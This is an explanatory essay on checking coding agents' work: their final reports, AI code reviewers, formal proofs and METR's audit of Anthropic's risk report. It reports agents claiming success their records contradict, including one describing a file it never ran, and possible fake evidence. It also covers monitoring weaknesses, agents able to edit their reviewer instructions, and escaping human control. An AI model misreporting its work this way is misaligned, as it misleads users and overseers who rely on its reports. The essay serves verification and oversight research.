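A user can give a coding agent's admission of failure much more credit than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares coding agents' final reports with the record of their work on a benchmark where they build other agents. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

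These counts don't measure whether agents intended to deceive. The agent in the database case had made a real repair and assumed that it worked, so it wasn't knowingly hiding a failure. Fake evidence is harder to explain as an honest mistake, but even then the annotators recorded what the agent did and could not establish why.

### Mistakes that recur in every run

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, shows why a user who reruns an agent to check its report can be misled when the runs reach the same solution. Four models each attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times, using the same simple harness. A run counted as submitted if the agent returned any change to the code.

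| Model | Runs submitted | Runs solved | Tasks submitted five times and wrong each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Gemini submitted patches least often, partly because it sometimes ran out of steps instead of submitting a wrong one, but it solved more tasks than GPT-5.

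When a model failed a task five times, its patches tended to resemble one another. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way in seven steps. The agreement between runs, and even between models, would have looked like evidence that the fix was correct.

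The models often returned to the same idea without writing the same code, so Mehta overstates the evidence by describing the repeated patches as nearly identical. For GPT-5, the textual overlap between failed patches for the same task averaged 0.27 on a scale where 1 is identical. Patches for unrelated tasks scored 0.01, but a low score is expected because they edit different programs. A measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.85 for patches for the same task and 0.53 for patches for unrelated tasks.

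Some of the repeated failures may also come from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model often failed and found serious flaws in most of them. An agent that follows a misleading task description will fail the hidden tests every time.

Mehta tried two prompts that might have broken the pattern. Asking GPT-5 to state its understanding of the bug before editing changed its success rate from 44.4% to 46.0%. Asking it to write a failing test first gave a rate of 44.0%. Claude didn't benefit from stating its understanding either.

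In another experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix before the agent started, so no change was needed. The models still edited the code in 60 to 90% of runs, and GPT-5 had the lowest rate. The test covered only ten tasks, but it suggests that agents tend to make changes rather than report that there is nothing to do.

### Checking the report and checking the work

The record often contradicts the report, and software can look for these contradictions. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report, compare each with the record up to that point, and return a verdict with supporting evidence. Using 2,356 claims from 409 reports, they compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

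FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, and the simple request scored 80.42%. The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector found about 420 of them and raised about 40 false alarms, while the simple request found about 290 and raised about 80. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the list had a "Load more" button instead. It also flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because no command had confirmed it, even though the installer normally creates that file.

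The 93.06% measures agreement with people who read the same record, and neither they nor the detector ran the code. A detector of this kind checks the report, which is a different task from checking the work. The log pattern shows how the two can come apart:

| The agent's final message | What the agent did | Is the report faithful? | Does the pattern work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pattern finds the date on every line with an IP address." | Tested six lines, all with the IP address first | No | No |
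| "The pattern passed six tests, all with the IP address first." | The same | Yes | No |
| "I ran the new pattern on the whole log." | Accepted either order, but ran it on ten lines | No | Yes |
| "I ran the new pattern on ten lines." | The same | Yes | Yes |

If a detector flagged the first message, the agent might write the second instead, and the pattern would be as faulty as before. The user would still be better off, because the second message shows which lines nobody has tried. But an agent could also avoid being flagged by claiming very little. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators score the report separately from the task and penalise reports that leave out real progress.

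Judging from a transcript whether the work succeeded is much harder. Advani gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the records of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The best AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, and giving the models a full specification of the task didn't improve it. The models rated runs higher when they ended with confident language, whatever the outcome. These models were older than the one behind FaithDetector and answered a different question, so the results don't show how well a current model would do.

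A simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany false success did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83. If people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using the program and 13% using the best judge. Half of the program's warnings would be false alarms. The program had also learned from the wording of past reports rather than the state of the database. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, 20 to 25% of the verdicts changed for both the program and the judges.

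Zhao and colleagues had a Claude model read the beginning of each run and judge whether it had already passed the point of no recovery. The model recognised 18.2% of the runs that had passed it when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when given the core requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. Without the requirements as an outside criterion, the model could do little more than notice that an agent was visibly struggling.

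An agent's report can be accurate in every detail even when its code is unsafe. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired security-sensitive Python code. They confirmed 170 cases where the code passed the available functional checks but contained a vulnerability. In one case, a program built a system command from text supplied by untrusted users, who could insert their own commands. The agent renamed some variables and limited the length of the text, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless text, so a report that they had passed would have been accurate.

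In 52 of the 170 cases, the agent introduced a vulnerability. In 36, it added a defence that an attacker could get around. The researchers chose tasks to find as many kinds of failure as possible, so 170 out of 1,030 isn't an estimate of how often this happens. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

Several of the systems assigned the model separate roles, such as planner, engineer and reviewer, and the reviewer rarely flagged the vulnerability. In one case, the planner didn't restrict which files a user could request, the engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the program because it did everything in the plan. The study can't measure how often reviewers succeed, because a vulnerability that a reviewer caught and removed would not be among the 170. Bai and colleagues found the remaining vulnerabilities by using programs that search code for dangerous operations,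 then reading all 252 suspicious results themselves.

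## Case reports of outside checks: code review in production, proof and audit

A company that merges agents' code every day needs checks beyond the agents' own reports. It can have another model review the code, have a program check a mathematical proof about the code, or let outsiders examine the company's claims. In each case, it matters who picked the evidence, who set the criterion and who could overrule the result.

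### Reviewers that run on every change

OpenAI and Anthropic run AI reviewers on all or nearly all of their own pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for merging into a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's reviewer, which the company trained as part of its Codex models. Most earlier tools showed a model only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code, but this reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. With both abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further. OpenAI added both abilities at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from running code.

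OpenAI deliberately let the reviewer miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off as the value of showing a developer one finding:

*value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A finding that is 50% likely to be right then saves 10 minutes on average (30 − 10 − 10), while one that is 30% likely to be right loses 6 (18 − 10 − 14). The break-even point is 37.5%, so the reviewer should not report findings less likely to be right than that. The threshold is lower where a bug would do more damage, and a project can adjust it through written instructions, such as an `AGENTS.md` file in the repository. An agent with permission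 to edit the repository may be able to edit that file too, so a person should review any change to it.

OpenAI accepts more false alarms from the models that grade code during training than from its production code reviewer. No developer has to read the grading models' output, and they can use extra information about the task.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself in the cloud. 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on people's pull requests. The reviewer and the writer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works about as well on Codex's code. But these two rates cover only comments that the reviewer made, so they don't reflect problems that both the writer and the reviewer miss.

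In a more direct test, OpenAI collected problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then counted how many the newer reviewer found with different amounts of computing. The newer reviewer found a large share of them with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, which supports the view that checking code can be easier than writing it. With less computing, however, its results fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. The test also probably understates shared blind spots, since it includes only problems that an AI reviewer had already caught.

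Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search a pull request for bugs in parallel, try to confirm each suspected bug, and rank the rest by severity. The average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Reviews found problems in 84% of Anthropic's own pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 problems per review, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5. One single-line change looked routine but would have broken the login checks of a live service. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have caught it alone. In TrueNAS, a storage system, the reviewer found an older bug in code next to the changes. The bug erased the stored encryption keys at every synchronisation.

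Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, while about half of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer led to no change. These figures measure different things, because a developer who finds a comment correct but trivial will ignore it without marking it as incorrect. Neither company reports how many bugs its reviewer missed in normal use, which is the number a user would most want. Both companies were also reporting on their own products. InfoQ (2026) found developers generally positive about Anthropic's tool, though some doubted that the price and the 20-minute wait would suit teams with many pull requests.

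People can overrule both reviewers. At OpenAI, code authors decide how to respond to a comment, and Anthropic's tool can't approve a pull request. The greater danger may be that people will not want to overrule a favourable review. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

A reviewer that uses the same model as the writer can still catch a serious mistake. One developer who was building a chat application with Claude Code reported that a second instance of the model found a security hole in code the first had just written. Any user could write to anyone else's chat by changing an identifier in the request. But two reviewing agents defended another mistake in the application, which hid its copy button, along with the like and dislike buttons, from visitors who weren't logged in. Copying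 text changes nothing on the server, so there was no reason to forbid it. The developer noticed the mistake, and the model then separated the buttons in two lines of code.

This is one person's account, but the two mistakes differ in how much the reviewer needed to know about the product. Almost every web application should stop strangers from writing to private chats, so the reviewer could apply that requirement without being told, but whether a visitor should be able to copy text depends on what the product is for.

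### How much a stated rule helps

Anthropic has measured how a reviewer performs when someone else supplies the criterion. In an experiment covered in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs in the unrepaired source code of four open-source projects. All were logic bugs, in which a program runs but breaks a rule it should obey. Compression software, for example, should return the original file when it unpacks a packed one. The model had to submit an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results, so the score did not depend on the model's own opinion.

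The model's review found 11 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and 20 when the researchers supplied them. When the model instead tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 without the supplied rules and all 21 with them. Even with a model's help, fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, found none without the rules and one with them.

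These conditions favored the model. The researchers knew which rule each bug broke, whereas someone looking for unknown bugs would have to list every rule that matters. The model also had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. It may have memorized some of the bugs in training, since recent Claude models could recall most of the bugs disclosed by 2024 without seeing any code.

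Newer models need less help from the rules. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised from memory, they found zero, one and five respectively. Memory might therefore explain much of the improvement, but not all of it.

### Proofs that a program checks

If someone states a rule in formal mathematics, an agent can try to prove that the code obeys it on every input the rule covers. A proof checker then checks each step of the proof. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that language models suit this work because it does no harm if they make things up, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

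The user of a proof checker has to trust its kernel, the small piece of code that applies the rules of logic. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, far more than anyone could read. The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day by running its checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, and that programmers have written its kernel in several languages to compare the results. Knight and Leveson's students showed that separately written programs can share mistakes, but a false proof would pass every kernel only if it happened to exploit a mistake common to all of them.

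Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the same division of labour to ordinary software. With a company named Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work has usually taken specialists years, and the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") outlines the procedure:

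1. Claude took a fuzz test that already existed for the library and turned it into a mathematical statement. The test looks for crashes on generated inputs, while the statement rules them out for every permitted input.
2. Claude wrote a proof of the statement for the compiled program, meaning the instructions that the processor carries out.
3. Rocq, a separate proof checker, accepted or rejected the proof.
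4. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof for the repaired version.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Ordinary fuzzing could easily run for years without trying such an input.

Claude took what it had to prove from existing fuzz tests, but it translated them itself, and a mistake in the translation could leave a valid proof of the wrong statement. The statements are also narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover only inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux. Within those limits, the proofs establish that the program doesn't crash or misuse memory, but not that it gives the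 right answer. The faulty log pattern would probably pass such a check, since it runs without trouble on a line that puts the date first but returns nothing.

### Who checks the statement

Persuasion cannot change a proof checker's result, but whoever writes the statement to be proved decides what is checked. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but object to treating such a run as evidence that the code is now correct, because a proof holds only for a particular description of the program and a particular statement of what it should do. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services and so benefits from this argument, but other projects have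 run into the same problem.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes checking the mathematics in one of the company's papers. A mistake in the trusted base, the part that the checker assumes is correct, made a theorem weaker than the paper's version, and the checker could not detect this. Claude had proved the stronger version along the way, although the weaker one would have been easier. The company found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the material easier for people to audit.

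A proof may also not match the software that people run. Anthropic's FlashProve produces evidence that a particular model wrote a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a formal description in Lean and working code. Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand.

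Reading the statements is still far less work than reading the proofs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code project, people helped define the security properties of libsignal, the software that encrypts Signal's messages, and approved the formal versions. Agents then wrote the proofs. Libnanews' *Signal* reports 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that somebody has to trust, or one line for every 250 that the proof checker handles.

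To test whether the statements could expose a real fault, the researchers also put back two bugs that Signal had fixed. The altered versions violated the stated properties. This test takes little effort and is useful for any specification, though it covers only mistakes someone has already thought of. For the log pattern, a user could check that the statement rules out the old pattern before relying on a proof about the new one.

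### An audit of a company's claims

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.) Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review covers a developer's claims about its models, so it doesn't show whether a given code change works. But Anthropic had assessed its own risk, and METR was a separate organisation that could disagree in public.

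METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR therefore agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This matters for the next report because the models will be more capable, so their limits will be a weaker reason to call the risk low.

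The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Even so, Anthropic had selected everything that METR read and could veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't change its conclusions. By the engineering definition of independence, the reviewers were separate from the developers but didn't control the evidence or the publication. METR found more when it could test things itself. Earlier in the year, one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and discovered several new weaknesses,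 some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

METR had much better access for a second review, which concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the group again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but this time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

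Mother Jones reports that Anthropic withheld from publication the most important evidence about the pace of its research, on the grounds that the data could help competitors. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR can publish unwelcome conclusions, and has done so twice, but readers can't examine all the evidence behind them, and the company decides whether METR can audit it again.

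Even with better access, an auditor would have to work out what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature while companies make few standardised claims that anyone could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. A proof checker, by contrast, applies an exact criterion, but people have to make sure it's the one they wanted.

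### When agents write more than people can read

Anthropic built its code reviewer because human review had become a bottleneck. Code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and reviewers at its customers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them carefully. After Anthropic introduced the tool, the share of its own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool presumably wrote many of those comments, so the rise doesn't show that people read more closely.

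Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report seeing fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix, though they give no numbers. This is encouraging, because careless review should eventually lead to more repairs.

However, a team that merges more code has more to repair, even if the share of faulty changes stays the same. If 2% of changes later need a fix, a team that merges 100 changes a month will have two to fix, and four if it merges 200. Such figures also leave out faults that nobody has noticed, so the faulty log pattern would count as a success until someone noticed that the dates were missing.
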